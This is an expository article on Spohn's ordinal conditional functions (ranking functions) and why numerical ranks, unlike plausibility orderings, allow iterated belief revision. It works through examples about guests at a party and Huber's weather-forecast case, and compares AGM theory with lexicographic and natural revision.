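# Ordinal conditional functions and plausibility orderings: what numerical ranks add to belief revision

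## Orderings of possible worlds and the problem of the second revision (up to 1983)

An ordinal conditional function, which most authors now call a ranking function, represents a state of belief mathematically. It assigns each complete way the world might be a number that measures how strongly an agent disbelieves that things are that way. The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed the idea in the early 1980s. It belongs to the theory of belief revision, a field between philosophy and logic that studies how a rational agent should change beliefs on receiving new information, particularly information that contradicts existing beliefs. Much of the work in this field uses no numbers, only a plausibility ordering, which shows whether one way the world might be is more plausible than another but not by how much.

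Numbers are harder to justify than comparisons. Most people could say that they would be more surprised to see Ann at a party than to see Bob, but few could say by how many units. Spohn (2007) conceded in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction* that his numbers "look arbitrary" beside the orderings his colleagues use. The case for numbers begins with a gap in the theory of orderings, which specifies how an agent should revise beliefs once but not how to revise them again.

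### Worlds, propositions and orderings

A possible world is a complete way things might be. In logicians' examples, it is usually an assignment of true or false to every basic statement, so two basic statements give four worlds. If the statements are "Ann is coming to the party" and "Bob is coming to the party", the worlds are *neither*, *only Bob*, *only Ann* and *both*. A proposition is the set of worlds in which a given statement is true. "Ann is coming" is the set that contains *only Ann* and *both*. "And" corresponds to the overlap of two sets, "not" corresponds to all the worlds outside a set, and one proposition implies another when the second contains the first.

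If propositions are sets of possible worlds, two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express one proposition, so an agent who believes the first believes the second, however hard it is to prove them equivalent. Spohn openly accepted this idealization in *Ordinal Conditional Functions*, the 1988 paper that set out his theory in English. He argued that it is only a small further idealization to require that the agent's beliefs be consistent and that the agent believe whatever follows from them. Under those requirements, a single non-empty set of worlds C represents everything the agent believes. C contains the worlds that the agent has not ruled out, and the agent believes exactly those propositions that contain all of C.

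Suppose now that the agent learns a proposition A. If C contains some A-worlds, the new set is the overlap of C and A, because the new information gives no reason to drop an old belief or to adopt anything that does not follow from the old beliefs together with A. If C contains no A-worlds, the new information contradicts the old beliefs. The new set should then be non-empty and lie inside A, but C does not determine which A-worlds it contains. Spohn called this second case very common and usually undramatic, since people find out all the time that they were wrong. He also thought that every attempt to find objective principles for it had failed.

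A plausibility ordering fills this gap. It is a total preorder, a relation "at least as plausible as" between worlds. Of any two worlds, one is at least as plausible as the other, and ties are allowed. If u is at least as plausible as v, and v as w, then u is at least as plausible as w. The ordering sorts the worlds into non-empty layers E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, with the most plausible worlds in E₀ and the next most plausible in E₁. (If there are infinitely many worlds, we must also require that every non-empty proposition has most plausible members, which is automatic if there are finitely many.) An agent believes a proposition if and only if it is true in all the most plausible worlds, so E₀ now takes the place of C.

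Here is the ordering for the party, from most to least plausible:

neither, only Bob, only Ann, both.

This agent believes that neither Ann nor Bob is coming. The rest of the ordering determines only the agent's conditional beliefs. An agent believes B conditional on A when B is true in all the most plausible A-worlds. Conditional on Ann's coming, this agent believes that Bob stays away, because *only Ann* is more plausible than *both*. Conditional on someone's coming, the agent believes that only Bob is coming. Believing B conditional on A is different from believing "either not A, or B". An agent who is sure that Ann is not coming believes "either Ann is not coming, or B" for any B, but does not believe both B and its negation conditional on Ann's coming.

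A second agent might have the ordering *neither, only Ann, only Bob, both*. The two agents believe the same things, but on hearing that someone is coming, the first would expect Bob and the second would expect Ann. If *only Bob* and *only Ann* were tied, an agent would conclude that exactly one guest is coming but have no opinion on which. An ordering therefore describes a state of mind more fully than a list of beliefs does, because it also describes how the agent is disposed to change those beliefs.

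### Revising once

In a single revision, an agent who learns A comes to believe whatever is true in all the most plausible A-worlds. To find these worlds, the agent goes down the stack to the first layer that contains an A-world. The A-worlds in that layer become the new set of worlds not ruled out. When the first agent learns that Ann is coming, it passes over *neither* and *only Bob*, stops at *only Ann*, and now believes that Ann is coming without Bob. The same rule covers the easy case, in which E₀ already contains A-worlds, because the search then ends at E₀.

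Why should a rational agent's responses have this shape? Spohn approached the matter from the other side. He began with a bare response scheme, a function g that takes each possible piece of information A to the set g(A) of worlds the agent would then leave open, and he imposed two conditions:

- g(A) is non-empty and lies inside A.
- If g(A) overlaps B, then g(A and B) is exactly that overlap.

The second condition applies the reasoning of the easy case to an agent who has supposed A and then adds something compatible with the result. The response schemes that meet both conditions correspond one-to-one with stacks of layers, and the proof shows how to read the layers off the responses. E₀ is what the agent leaves open on learning nothing. E₁ is what the agent would leave open on learning that the true world is not in E₀, E₂ is what would remain open on learning that it is in neither E₀ nor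 E₁, and so on until the worlds run out. In the party example, the agent would believe that Bob alone is coming on learning that someone is, and that Ann alone is coming on learning that this too is wrong, which leaves *both* as the last layer. The ordering therefore contains no information about the agent beyond the responses. It does not explain why the agent finds Bob the likelier guest, and Spohn did not intend it to. He wanted a structure that determines the response, whatever its source. He also pointed out that David Lewis had proved essentially the same theorem in 1973 for his theory of counterfactual conditionals.

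Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson reached the same rule through postulates in a 1985 paper, and their theory is known by their initials, AGM. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, they built on a discussion of rational belief change that Isaac Levi and William Harper had begun in the 1970s. AGM theory has eight postulates for revision. The agent believes all consequences of the revised beliefs, accepts the new information, stays consistent if the information is consistent, and responds in the same way to equivalent sentences. The agent adds nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the new information together, and gives nothing up when the two are compatible. Under the last two postulates, revising by "A and B" has the same result as revising by A and then simply adding B, provided the revision by A has not ruled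 B out. Spohn noted that, for propositions instead of sentences, all eight reduce to the two conditions on g.

Revision is therefore closely tied to orderings, as two theorems show. Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, adapted Lewis's nested spheres of worlds, placing them around the set of worlds that the agent leaves open. As Huber presents the result in *Ranking Theory*, a way of revising satisfies the eight postulates if and only if some system of spheres generates it, with the revised beliefs given by the overlap between A and the smallest sphere that overlaps A. Each larger sphere adds a layer of less plausible worlds, so a system of spheres is equivalent to a plausibility ordering. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proved the version that computer scientists usually cite, for languages with finitely many basic statements. In the formulation of Aravanis (2025),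 in *Darwiche and Pearl's Iterated Belief Revision*, a revision function satisfies the postulates exactly when each set of beliefs can be assigned a total preorder that ranks the worlds compatible with those beliefs first, and the revised beliefs are what holds in the most plausible worlds where the new information is true. Sauerwald and co-authors (2021) have since extended this characterization to every logic with a classical notion of truth in a model.

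The AGM theory therefore works well for a single change of belief. Ranking theory is compatible with it and gives the same results in such cases.

### Where the rule runs out

The problem is that the rule takes an ordering as input but returns only a set of worlds, the new E₀, without any levels beneath it.

In the party example, the agent has learned that Ann is coming and now believes that she is coming alone. Then a friend remarks that Ann never goes anywhere without Bob, and the agent takes this to be true of tonight as well, which rules out *only Ann*. Whether the agent should now conclude that both are coming or that Ann is not coming depends on the order of the remaining three worlds in its new state, which the rule does not specify. Counting ties, there are thirteen ways to order three worlds beneath *only Ann*, and all of them fit the new beliefs equally well.

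An agent can keep using the old ordering, revising each time by the conjunction of everything learned so far, only as long as the pieces of information are consistent. If one caller reports that Ann is coming and a later one that she is not, the conjunction is true in no world, so there are no worlds to select. Using the old ordering with only the latest piece of information also fails, because the agent then forgets everything learned in between.

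Huber gives an example in which the missing order matters to someone with ordinary beliefs. Sophia believes that it will rain on Tuesday, that Wednesday will be sunny, and that weather forecasts are always right. On Monday she comes to believe that the forecast predicts rain for both days. She trusts forecasts more firmly than she believes that Wednesday will be sunny, so she gives up the belief about Wednesday. Then Tuesday turns out to be sunny. Either she misheard the forecast, or forecasts are not always right, or both. Which of these she should believe depends on whether she now trusts what she heard on Monday more or less than she trusts forecasts, and her first revision did not settle that. This violates what Gärdenfors and Hans Rott later called the principle of categorical matching, which requires a theory to represent the agent's state in the same way after a revision as before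 it.

AGM theory does not avoid the problem, even though Katsuno and Mendelzon assign an ordering to every set of beliefs, including the revised one, so that a second revision is always formally defined. The eight postulates do not connect the ordering for the old beliefs with the ordering for the new ones, so any of the thirteen arrangements may follow, whatever the agent thought before. The assignment also gives each set of beliefs only one ordering, so it must treat the two party agents alike although one expects Bob and the other expects Ann. Aravanis treats it as established that the postulates permit unreasonable behaviour over successive revisions for this sort of reason.

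William Harper had seen the problem in probability theory in *Rational Belief Change, Popper Functions and Counterfactuals*, published in 1975 and again in a 1976 collection. Orthodox Bayesians represent belief by probabilities and learning by conditionalization, so that when an agent learns C, the new probability of each proposition is its old probability given C. If the agent fully accepts A, giving it probability 1, then A keeps probability 1 given any C of positive probability, and conditionalizing on a C of probability 0 would require dividing by zero. The agent can therefore never learn anything that would make it give up A. Harper turned to Popper functions, which take conditional probability as basic and define it even for conditions of probability 0, so an agent can learn something it had been certain was false. This revision yields new unconditional probabilities but does not specify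 the new probabilities conditional on propositions that now have probability 0, so Harper observed that the agent's beliefs are open to correction, but "this only extends as far as one correction".

Harper's remedy was to put conditionals among the things the agent believes. For any propositions A and B, the field of propositions also includes "if it were that A, it would be that B", which the agent accepts exactly when the smallest revision that brings in A also brings in B. The conditionals of this kind that the agent accepts given C then determine what it will believe conditional on A after learning C. Nested conditionals handle third and fourth revisions. A note added in proof reports a letter from Robert Stalnaker, who had shown that the models trivialize. If the agent gives A some probability but gives B none conditional on A, then once it has learned A, B counts as absurd and can never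 be accepted. The remedy thus excluded the second corrections it was meant to allow. Harper replied by letting the content of a conditional shift with what the agent accepts at the time, which he offered as a promising direction but did not work out there.

Spohn came to the problem from causation. He dates his statement of it to a section of his habilitation thesis (the second dissertation of a German academic career), *Eine Theorie der Kausalität* ("A Theory of Causality"), which he submitted at Munich in 1983. In 1988 he reported that Harper's paper was the only place he had found the problem explicitly recognized in this form. He put the problem in strong terms then and in stronger ones later, writing in *Ranks AGM Style* that a theory without an answer "does not deserve its name" because it does not specify how belief changes over time.

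Spohn was not persuaded by the solutions then available. Harper's conditionals enrich the objects of belief, but Spohn thought it was the description of the believer that needed enriching. If conditionals express how the agent would revise, then believing one amounts to having beliefs about one's own beliefs, and a theory of changing one's mind about a party should not need those. Some logicians interpret nested conditionals by giving every possible world its own ordering, but Spohn could not see what such an assignment would mean as a description of one person's state of belief. Gärdenfors, in work published in 1984, could handle successive changes by pairing the agent's beliefs with a relation of epistemic importance, but only by holding that relation fixed throughout. Yet how important a belief is to an agent seems as open to change as the belief itself.

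### Two repairs and three objections

The obvious approach is a rule that takes an ordering and a piece of information and returns a new ordering. Spohn considered two such rules and rejected both. Later authors revived and defended them under the names lexicographic revision and natural revision.

Lexicographic revision puts every A-world ahead of every other world and keeps the existing order within each group. After the agent has accepted A, it seems plausible that A-worlds are less disbelieved than the rest. Information about A alone also gives no reason to reorder the worlds within either group. Together, these two assumptions determine the new ordering completely. Natural revision, by contrast, moves only the most plausible A-worlds to the front and keeps the remaining worlds in their existing order.

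For an agent who starts with *neither, only Bob, only Ann, both*, the two rules give the following orderings, again from most to least plausible.

| What the agent learns | Lexicographic revision | Natural revision |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is coming | only Ann, both, neither, only Bob | only Ann, neither, only Bob, both |
| Ann is coming, then Bob is coming | both, only Bob, only Ann, neither | only Bob, only Ann, neither, both |
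| Bob is coming, then Ann is coming | both, only Ann, only Bob, neither | only Ann, only Bob, neither, both |
| Both are coming, in one message | both, neither, only Bob, only Ann | both, neither, only Bob, only Ann |

Spohn's first objection was that such changes are not reversible. Suppose the second agent, whose ordering is *neither, only Ann, only Bob, both*, also learns that Ann is coming. Lexicographic revision gives *only Ann, both, neither, only Bob*, the same ordering it gave the first agent. The agents' original orderings differed, but they cannot be recovered from the new one. If it then turns out that Ann is not coming, the rule gives both agents *neither, only Bob, only Ann, both*. The first agent happens to return to its original ordering. The second used to consider *only Ann* more plausible than *only Bob* and now considers it less plausible, merely because it received a false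 report about Ann that was later withdrawn.

The loss extends beyond this pair. Counting ties, five different orderings have *neither* alone at the front and become *only Ann, both, neither, only Bob* once the agent has learned that Ann is coming. Spohn added that remembering how far down the ordering the first A-world used to be does not help. If one knows that *only Ann* was in the layer just below *neither*, four of the five candidates remain. Natural revision also sends both agents to one ordering, *only Ann, neither, only Bob, both*, and when the report about Ann is withdrawn, this time the first agent ends up with the wrong ordering.

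On why this matters, Spohn said only that one would certainly want to be able to account for reversible changes. People do take back what they have told us. When nothing has happened except a report and its retraction, it is hard to see what could justify an agent in forming a new opinion about Bob, even if, as a defender of orderings could reply, a rational agent has no duty to keep a record of its former states.

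The table illustrates the complaint about the order of information. News about Ann and news about Bob do not conflict, and Spohn argued that in such a case it should not matter which arrives first or whether they arrive together. Under lexicographic revision the agent ends up believing that both are coming in all three cases, but the resulting orderings differ. If the agent then learns that at least one of the two has cancelled, an agent who heard about Ann first will believe that only Bob is coming, one who heard about Bob first will believe that only Ann is, and one who got a single message will believe that nobody is. Natural revision fails even without this further message. An agent who learns that Ann is coming and then that Bob is coming ends up believing that only Bob is, having dropped the news about Ann although nobody contradicted it.

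Spohn objected that under these rules the order in which information arrives is irrelevant only in trivial cases, although it should be irrelevant in normal cases. He accepted that order can matter when two pieces of information conflict, since it may well be right for the later one to prevail.

The remaining complaint is about firmness, or how strongly the agent comes to hold the new belief. In the table's first row, lexicographic revision has moved *both* from the very bottom of the ordering to a place above *neither*, the world that the agent took to be actual a moment earlier. Only the most certain information could justify that. Natural revision errs the other way and treats the news as barely reliable. The two rules give different results when the agent is then told that Ann never comes without Bob, which eliminates *only Ann*. After lexicographic revision, the agent moves to *both*,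 keeping the news about Ann and accepting what used to be the least plausible world of all, whereas after natural revision the agent returns to *neither* and gives up the news about Ann. Either reaction may be sensible, depending on whether the news came from Ann herself or from a stranger in the street, but neither rule can take the source into account.

Spohn concluded that if neither the strongest nor the weakest degree of acceptance is right in general, then no fixed degree is, and the input to a revision has to include how firmly the agent accepts the information. This looks sound, but it does not yet show that numbers are needed. Firmness can be comparative. Huber describes later methods in which the input specifies that the agent is to hold A at least as firmly as some other, named belief, and an ordering is enough for that. Spohn also had not proved that orderings are inadequate.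 He tried two rules, found problems with both, and judged that the case for orderings looked hopeless.

The lost starting points motivate the move to numbers, because in that case Spohn could say exactly where the information disappears. Lexicographic revision goes through the old layers one at a time, first collecting the A-worlds from each and then the rest. When a layer has no worlds of the kind being collected, it leaves a blank, which an ordering cannot record. If the blanks are kept, the first agent, on learning that Ann is coming, arrives at *only Ann, both, neither, only Bob*, with blanks only after the last world. The second arrives at *only Ann*, blank, *both*, *neither*, blank, *only Bob*. The worlds are in the same order in both sequences, but the distances between successive worlds differ.

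## Spohn's ranks: degrees of disbelief and revision by shifting (1983 to 1988)

The simplest remedy is to keep the blanks. If we number the places in each sequence from 0 and include the blanks, the first agent has *only Ann* at 0, *both* at 1, *neither* at 2 and *only Bob* at 3, and the second has the same worlds at 0, 2, 3 and 5. If the report about Ann turns out to be false, each agent can restore the original ordering by moving *neither* and *only Bob* back up as one block and the two Ann-worlds back down as another. To do this, the agent needs to remember only how far down the first Ann-world used to be. That number did not help once the rule had deleted the blanks.

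Spohn described this as a technically small trick on which everything depended. It changes what counts as a state of belief, since he regarded two states as different even if they order the worlds identically and differ only in where the gaps lie. The distances between worlds therefore carry information, and a theory of revision has to add and subtract ranks as well as compare them. Distances also allow many positions for the worlds that contradict the news, and the firmness that Spohn wanted in the input determines which one they take.

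Spohn found the solution in April 1982, after months of trying to complete Gärdenfors's account of conditional belief so that he could use it in a theory of causation.

### Ranks of worlds and of propositions

An ordinal conditional function κ assigns every possible world an ordinal number, its rank, and gives at least one world rank 0. The first ordinals are the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which are enough for finite examples. The agent does not disbelieve worlds at rank 0, and the higher a world's rank, the more strongly the agent disbelieves that it is the actual world. A rank may contain no worlds even when a higher rank does.

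A non-empty proposition has the rank of its least disbelieved world:

κ(A) = min {κ(w) : w is in A}.

It follows that "A or B" has the smaller of the ranks of A and B, and that at least one of A and not-A has rank 0, since any world at rank 0 lies in one or the other. The agent believes A if every world at rank 0 is an A-world, that is, if κ(not-A) is greater than 0. The firmness of that belief is κ(not-A). Rank 0 for A means only that the agent does not disbelieve A. If A and not-A both have rank 0, the agent has no opinion about A.

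Defining belief as disbelief in the negation is roundabout. In *A Survey of Ranking Theory*, Spohn (2009) also defined positive ranks, which measure belief directly. He still preferred negative ranks, because the ranks of single worlds then determine the ranks of all propositions and because the parallels with probability are easier to see.

Two states for the party will serve as the main example. Both have the ordering *neither, only Bob, only Ann, both*.

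| World | Rank in κ | Rank in λ |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| only Bob | 1 | 1 |
| only Ann | 2 | 2 |
| both | 3 | 6 |

In both states, the agent believes with firmness 2 that Ann is not coming and with firmness 1 that Bob is not coming. The states differ only in how strongly the agent disbelieves that both will come.

The rank of a proposition is the minimum of the ranks of its worlds, whereas its probability is the sum of their probabilities. Spohn compared worlds under probability to parties fighting over a fixed territory, and ranked worlds to runners in a race. A proposition is like a team that does as well as its best runner. The slower runners still matter, because they determine how the team does if the best one drops back. For example, if the agent comes to disbelieve *only Ann* very strongly, the rank of "Ann is coming" rises from 2 to 3 in κ but to 6 in λ.

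Spohn used ordinals because, with infinitely many worlds, a stack of layers may continue beyond every finite position. The first ordinal after all the natural numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1 and so on. Any non-empty set of ordinals has a smallest member, so the minimum in the definition always exists. Spohn acknowledged that natural numbers would be simpler, but he wanted the generality and thought larger ranks might represent beliefs that people hold against seemingly any amount of contrary evidence. However, the order in which ordinals are added matters, since 1 + ω equals ω, while ω + 1 is greater. Subtraction therefore has to work from the left, with −α + β defined as the one ordinal that gives β when added after α.

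Spohn later called this arithmetic awkward and gave it up. In the 2009 survey, a ranking function defined on worlds assigns each world a natural number or infinity. Every nonempty set of natural numbers has a smallest member, so the worlds in an infinite proposition always have a lowest rank. Sets of positive real numbers may have no smallest member, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Real ranks still work well if there are only finitely many propositions, and the survey's most general definition allows them. The contradictory proposition has rank infinity. In 1988 Spohn had given it no rank and had not let any other proposition have a maximal one, because under his rules an agent who disbelieved something to the maximum could never stop disbelieving it. From here on, ranks are natural numbers unless stated otherwise.

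### Conditional ranks and the shift

So far the definitions use only comparisons. Subtraction enters with the conditional rank, the degree to which the agent disbelieves B given A:

κ(B|A) = κ(A∩B) − κ(A).

Here A∩B is the proposition that A and B are both true. The definition subtracts the implausibility of A, leaving what B adds to it. Rearranging gives κ(A∩B) = κ(A) + κ(B|A), so the disbelief in a conjunction is the disbelief in one part plus the disbelief in the other given the first. The rank of Bob's coming given that Ann comes is 3 − 2 = 1 in κ and 6 − 2 = 4 in λ.

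Spohn considers the notion of conditional rank "the distinctive mark of ranking theory". He also uses it to explain why ranks should obey the minimum rule. Suppose an agent's conditional beliefs must be consistent. Then, given that A or B is true, the agent may not disbelieve both A and B, so at least one of them has conditional rank 0. By the definition of conditional rank, the smaller of κ(A) and κ(B) must equal κ(A or B), which is the minimum rule.

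Conditional ranks determine how an agent should revise. Suppose the agent learns A, which is neither contradictory nor trivially true, and comes to hold it with firmness n. The (A, n)-conditionalization of κ assigns each world w this new rank:

- κ(w) − κ(A), if w is an A-world;
- κ(w) − κ(not-A) + n, if it is not.

The A-worlds shift together until the best of them has rank 0, and the other worlds shift together until the best of them has rank n. Distances within each group stay the same. Lexicographic revision also preserves the order within each group, but it puts every A-world ahead of every other world. Spohn dropped that requirement and let n determine how far the groups move relative to each other.

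No such rule works for orderings because shifting can lead out of the class of gapless orderings, an observation he credited to Godehard Link. If the agent in κ learns with firmness 3 that Ann is coming, the new ranks are *only Ann* 0, *both* 1, *neither* 3 and *only Bob* 4. Rank 2 is now empty, although κ had no gaps. A shifted ranking function, however, is always another ranking function, so the agent can keep revising as new information arrives.

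The firmness n can depend on the source of the information. In Spohn's example, someone learns that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle from a sensationalist newspaper, a serious one, a Brazilian government announcement, a television documentary, a zoologist's article in *Nature*, or seeing them in person. One could object that these are six different pieces of information. Spohn replies that the agent's stock of propositions may be too coarse to distinguish them. It may contain the proposition about tigers but none about newspapers or documentaries, in which case the differences between the sources can appear only as differences in firmness. This explains why a theory needs the parameter but not how to measure it, and critics pressed him for years on what the numbers mean.

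### Two agents with one ordering

Both agents at the party now learn, with firmness 2, that Ann is coming, and then, again with firmness 2, that Bob is coming.

| World | κ | κ after Ann | κ after Ann, then Bob | λ | λ after Ann | λ after Ann, then Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| only Bob | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| only Ann | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| both | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

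In κ, "Ann is coming" has rank 2, so *only Ann* and *both* each drop by 2, to 0 and 1. "Ann is not coming" has rank 0, so *neither* and *only Bob* each rise by 2, to 2 and 3. In λ, the same steps put *only Ann* at 0, *neither* at 2 and *only Bob* at 3, but *both* drops only from 6 to 4, which leaves it in last place. The two agents still hold the same beliefs at this stage, namely that Ann is coming and Bob is not.

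The two agents draw different conclusions when they learn that Bob is coming. Among the worlds where Bob comes, the κ-agent ranks *both* at 1 and *only Bob* at 3, so it concludes that both are coming. The λ-agent ranks *only Bob* at 3 and *both* at 4, so it concludes that Bob is coming alone and gives up its belief about Ann.

No rule that uses only the ordering could produce this result, because the agents started with the same ordering and received the same news. After the first piece of news, the κ-agent has the ordering that lexicographic revision gives, and the λ-agent has the one that natural revision gives. Each of these two rejected rules is right for one of the agents in this case, but the initial ordering doesn't determine which rule suits which agent.

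The conclusion can also depend on how firmly the agent accepts the news about Ann. With firmness 4 or more, the λ-agent would also have concluded that both were coming, and with firmness 3 it would have had no opinion about Ann. The κ-agent concludes that both are coming at any positive firmness.

It is easy to imagine people who react in each of these ways. One may think that Ann and Bob barely know each other, and the other that they have just quarrelled and will avoid meeting. Both expect neither guest, would be less surprised to see Bob alone than Ann alone, and would be most surprised to see the two together. A theory that describes these two people identically has to prescribe the same reaction to both, so it will be wrong about one of them. A defender of orderings who rejects distances could still object that the example begs the question by treating κ and λ as different states, but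 the difference between the two people can be described without mentioning distances.

Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision II*, applies the same arithmetic to the story of Sophia and the weather forecast. At first Sophia believes with firmness 1 that Wednesday will be sunny, with firmness 5 that it will rain on Tuesday, and with firmness 7 that forecasts are always right. The proposition that the forecast predicts rain for both days has rank 2. On Monday she learns with firmness 13 that the forecast does predict this. She then gives up her belief that Wednesday will be sunny and believes with firmness 7 that it will rain that day. She still believes that forecasts are always right, but with firmness 6.

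Then Tuesday turns out to be sunny, which she also accepts with firmness 13. She now believes with firmness 11 both that forecasts are not always right and that she heard Monday's forecast correctly. She also believes again, with firmness 1, that Wednesday will be sunny. Among the worlds where she heard a mistaken forecast and Tuesday is sunny, the best one with a sunny Wednesday originally had rank 9 and the best one without had rank 10. Both shifts preserved that difference of 1, although it had no effect on her beliefs between Monday and Tuesday.

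### Reasons and independence

Ranks can represent this kind of quarrel, which orderings in general cannot. Spohn defined A as a reason for B if the agent believes B more firmly, or disbelieves it less, given A than given not-A. In symbols, either κ(not-B|A) is greater than κ(not-B|not-A), or κ(B|A) is less than κ(B|not-A). He gave this definition in a note correcting an earlier paper, where he had tried to define reasons using only the agent's response scheme.

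In λ, Bob's coming has rank 4 given that Ann comes, but rank 1 given that she does not, so Ann's coming is a reason against Bob's. Bob's coming is also a reason against Ann's, which has rank 5 given that he comes and rank 2 given that he does not. In κ, Bob's coming has rank 1 whether or not Ann comes, so neither guest's coming is a reason for or against the other's.

Two propositions are independent when their ranks add up, so that κ(A∩B) = κ(A) + κ(B), and the same holds when either or both are replaced by their negations. In κ the rank of *both* is 3, which is 2 for Ann plus 1 for Bob. In λ it is 6, which is 3 more than the sum. In a third state, with *neither* at 0, *only Bob* at 2, *only Ann* at 4 and *both* at 5, the rank of *both* is 1 less than the sum of 4 for Ann and 2 for Bob, so each arrival is a reason for the other. All three states have the same ordering, so we cannot tell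 from the ordering whether the agent takes Ann's arrival to be a reason for Bob's, a reason against it or irrelevant to it.

Under the best definition of independence Spohn could find for orderings, A is independent of B if learning B and learning not-B would leave the agent with the same attitude to A, whether belief, disbelief or neither. This definition makes far too many propositions independent. For example, anything the agent believes is independent of anything on which it has no opinion. In the party example, both agents expect Bob to stay away whether or not Ann comes, so the two arrivals are independent by this definition in both λ and κ.

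An ordering does capture some reasons, however. Spohn distinguishes four kinds. A sufficient reason makes the difference between believing something and not believing it, and a necessary reason makes the difference between disbelieving it and not disbelieving it. An ordering captures both, because it determines what the agent believes under each condition. An additional reason strengthens a belief that the agent would have anyway, and an insufficient reason weakens a disbelief without removing it. Detecting these last two kinds requires comparing two distances. For the λ-agent, Ann's coming is an additional reason to think that Bob will stay away, because it raises the firmness of that belief from 1 to 4. An ordering sometimes determines which distance is larger. If the worlds were ordered *neither, only Ann, both, only Bob*, the step from *only Ann* to *both* would be shorter than the step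 from *neither* to *only Bob*, because it would lie inside it. In κ and λ the two steps do not overlap, so the ordering does not determine their relative size.

Independence also determines how far the effects of a revision spread. Spohn proved that if one subject is independent of another, changing the agent's ranks on the second does not affect its ranks on the first. However firmly the κ-agent accepts that Ann is coming, the rank of Bob's coming stays at 1. In λ, it rises from 1 to 3 when the agent accepts the news about Ann with firmness 2. With infinite ordinals, independence need not be mutual, because the sum of two ranks can depend on the order of addition. This was another reason to prefer natural numbers. Spohn also proved theorems on conditional independence that closely match those of probability theory. He needed these theorems for his account of causation.

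Huber points out that two independent propositions remain independent after a shift on either of them. Most authors consider this property, called rigidity, an advantage. Jonathan Weisberg objects that because of it, neither ranking theory nor Bayesianism can explain how an agent may come to distrust a perception. The problem also arises for reports. Suppose an agent considers Ann's plans independent of whether tonight's caller is a prankster. The caller reports that Ann is coming, and the agent shifts on "Ann is coming". The two remain independent, so discovering that the caller is a prankster leaves the belief about Ann as firm as before. The agent can avoid this by treating the call itself as what it learned, but then it must already have ranks connecting calls, pranksters and Ann. That is hard to reconcile with the reply about the tigers, which allowed the agent to have no propositions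 about its sources.

### Taking news back, changing the order, giving up a belief

Spohn had objected that changes in plausibility orderings cannot be reversed and depend too much on the order in which information arrives. His theorems show how far his own rule avoids these problems.

Spohn's theorem shows that such a change can always be reversed. If A has rank 0 and not-A has rank m in the original state, and the agent then comes to accept either A or not-A with any firmness, conditionalizing on A with firmness m restores the original state. At the party, "Ann is not coming" starts at rank 0 and "Ann is coming" at rank 2, so an agent who has accepted the report about Ann can undo it by accepting with firmness 2 that she is not coming. In κ, this returns *neither* and *only Bob* from 2 and 3 to 0 and 1, and *only Ann* and *both* from 0 and 1 to 2 and 3. In λ, *both* returns from 4 to 6.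 Whether it started in κ or λ, the agent forms no new opinion about Bob.

The theorem on the order of news assumes that "A and B", "A and not-B" and "not-A and B" all have rank 0, so that the agent has no opinion on A or on B and rules out at most the case in which both are false. Learning A with firmness m and then B with firmness n then gives the same result as learning them in the opposite order. Either way, "A and B" ends at rank 0, "A and not-B" at n, "not-A and B" at m, and the remaining case at m + n plus its original rank. If m and n are infinite ordinals, the theorem also requires that m + n = n + m. Spohn remarked that the result holds under more general conditions, but he found the calculations too clumsy to be worth setting out.

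The theorem does not cover the party example, since both agents begin by disbelieving that either guest will come. Order still makes no difference to the κ-agent. If it learns about Bob first and then Ann, both with firmness 2, it ends with *both* at 0, *only Bob* and *only Ann* at 2, and *neither* at 4, as in the table. Order does matter for the λ-agent. If it hears about Ann and then Bob, it ends up believing that only Bob is coming, while the opposite order leaves it believing that only Ann is. Spohn accepted that order can matter when reports conflict, and these two reports conflict for the λ-agent, although they are logically consistent.

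But part of his complaint also applies to his own rule, because two separate messages can lead to a different state from a single combined one. If the κ-agent learns with firmness 2 that both guests are coming, the new ranks are *both* 0, *neither* 2, *only Bob* 3 and *only Ann* 4, which differ from those in the table. If it then hears that someone has cancelled, it will expect nobody, whereas after two separate messages it would expect exactly one guest without knowing which. Spohn acknowledges that two successive shifts do not in general amount to one. One can defend the rule by saying that two reports, each firm on its own, are a different input from one report that is firm only as a whole. This defence does not work for lexicographic revision, because its input has no firmness.

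The rule also covers changes in which the agent learns nothing new. If the agent already believes A with firmness m, conditionalizing on A with a larger n strengthens the belief, and with a smaller positive n weakens it. The agent still believes the same propositions, but its later revisions may differ. With n = 0, A and not-A both end at rank 0, and the agent no longer has an opinion about A. Belief revision theory calls this contraction. If the κ-agent gives up its belief that Ann is not coming, it has *neither* and *only Ann* at 0 and *only Bob* and *both* at 1. It still believes that Bob will stay away. Spohn notes that revision and contraction defined in this way satisfy all the original AGM postulates. Because n = 0 presupposes no unit of measurement, contraction later gave him a way to measure ranks.

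### Evidence that leaves several possibilities open

Richard Jeffrey's 1965 rule for probabilities covers cases where new information does not come as a single proposition that the agent accepts. Experience changes the probabilities of several mutually exclusive possibilities, and the agent adjusts its other probabilities to fit. Spohn adapted this rule to ranks. Suppose E₁, E₂ and so on partition the worlds, and experience gives these cells new ranks n₁, n₂ and so on, at least one of which is 0. A world w in Eᵢ then gets the rank κ(w) − κ(Eᵢ) + nᵢ. All worlds in a cell shift by the same amount, and (A, n)-conditionalization is the special case with two cells, A at 0 and not-A at n.

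Huber's *Ranking Functions* adapts an example from Jeffrey. A hotel guest is certain that the carpet in her room is beige, brown or black but has no opinion on which. She disbelieves with rank 3 that the furniture is dark if the carpet is brown or if it is black, but does not disbelieve it if the carpet is beige. At first she has no opinion about the furniture. She opens the door late at night, with the curtains closed and the light off, and the carpet looks rather dark. Beige moves to rank 1, while brown and black stay at 0. The new rank of dark furniture is the smallest of 0 + 1, 3 + 0 and 3 + 0, which is 1. She now weakly believes that the furniture is not dark, although she has learned nothing about the furniture itself and has not decided between brown and black.

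This general rule is also reversible, since the agent can undo a change by giving the cells their old ranks again. Unlike the simple rule, the general rule can also represent the combined effect of two successive shifts. But in the party example, this requires a partition with one cell for each of the four worlds, so the input already specifies the entire new state.

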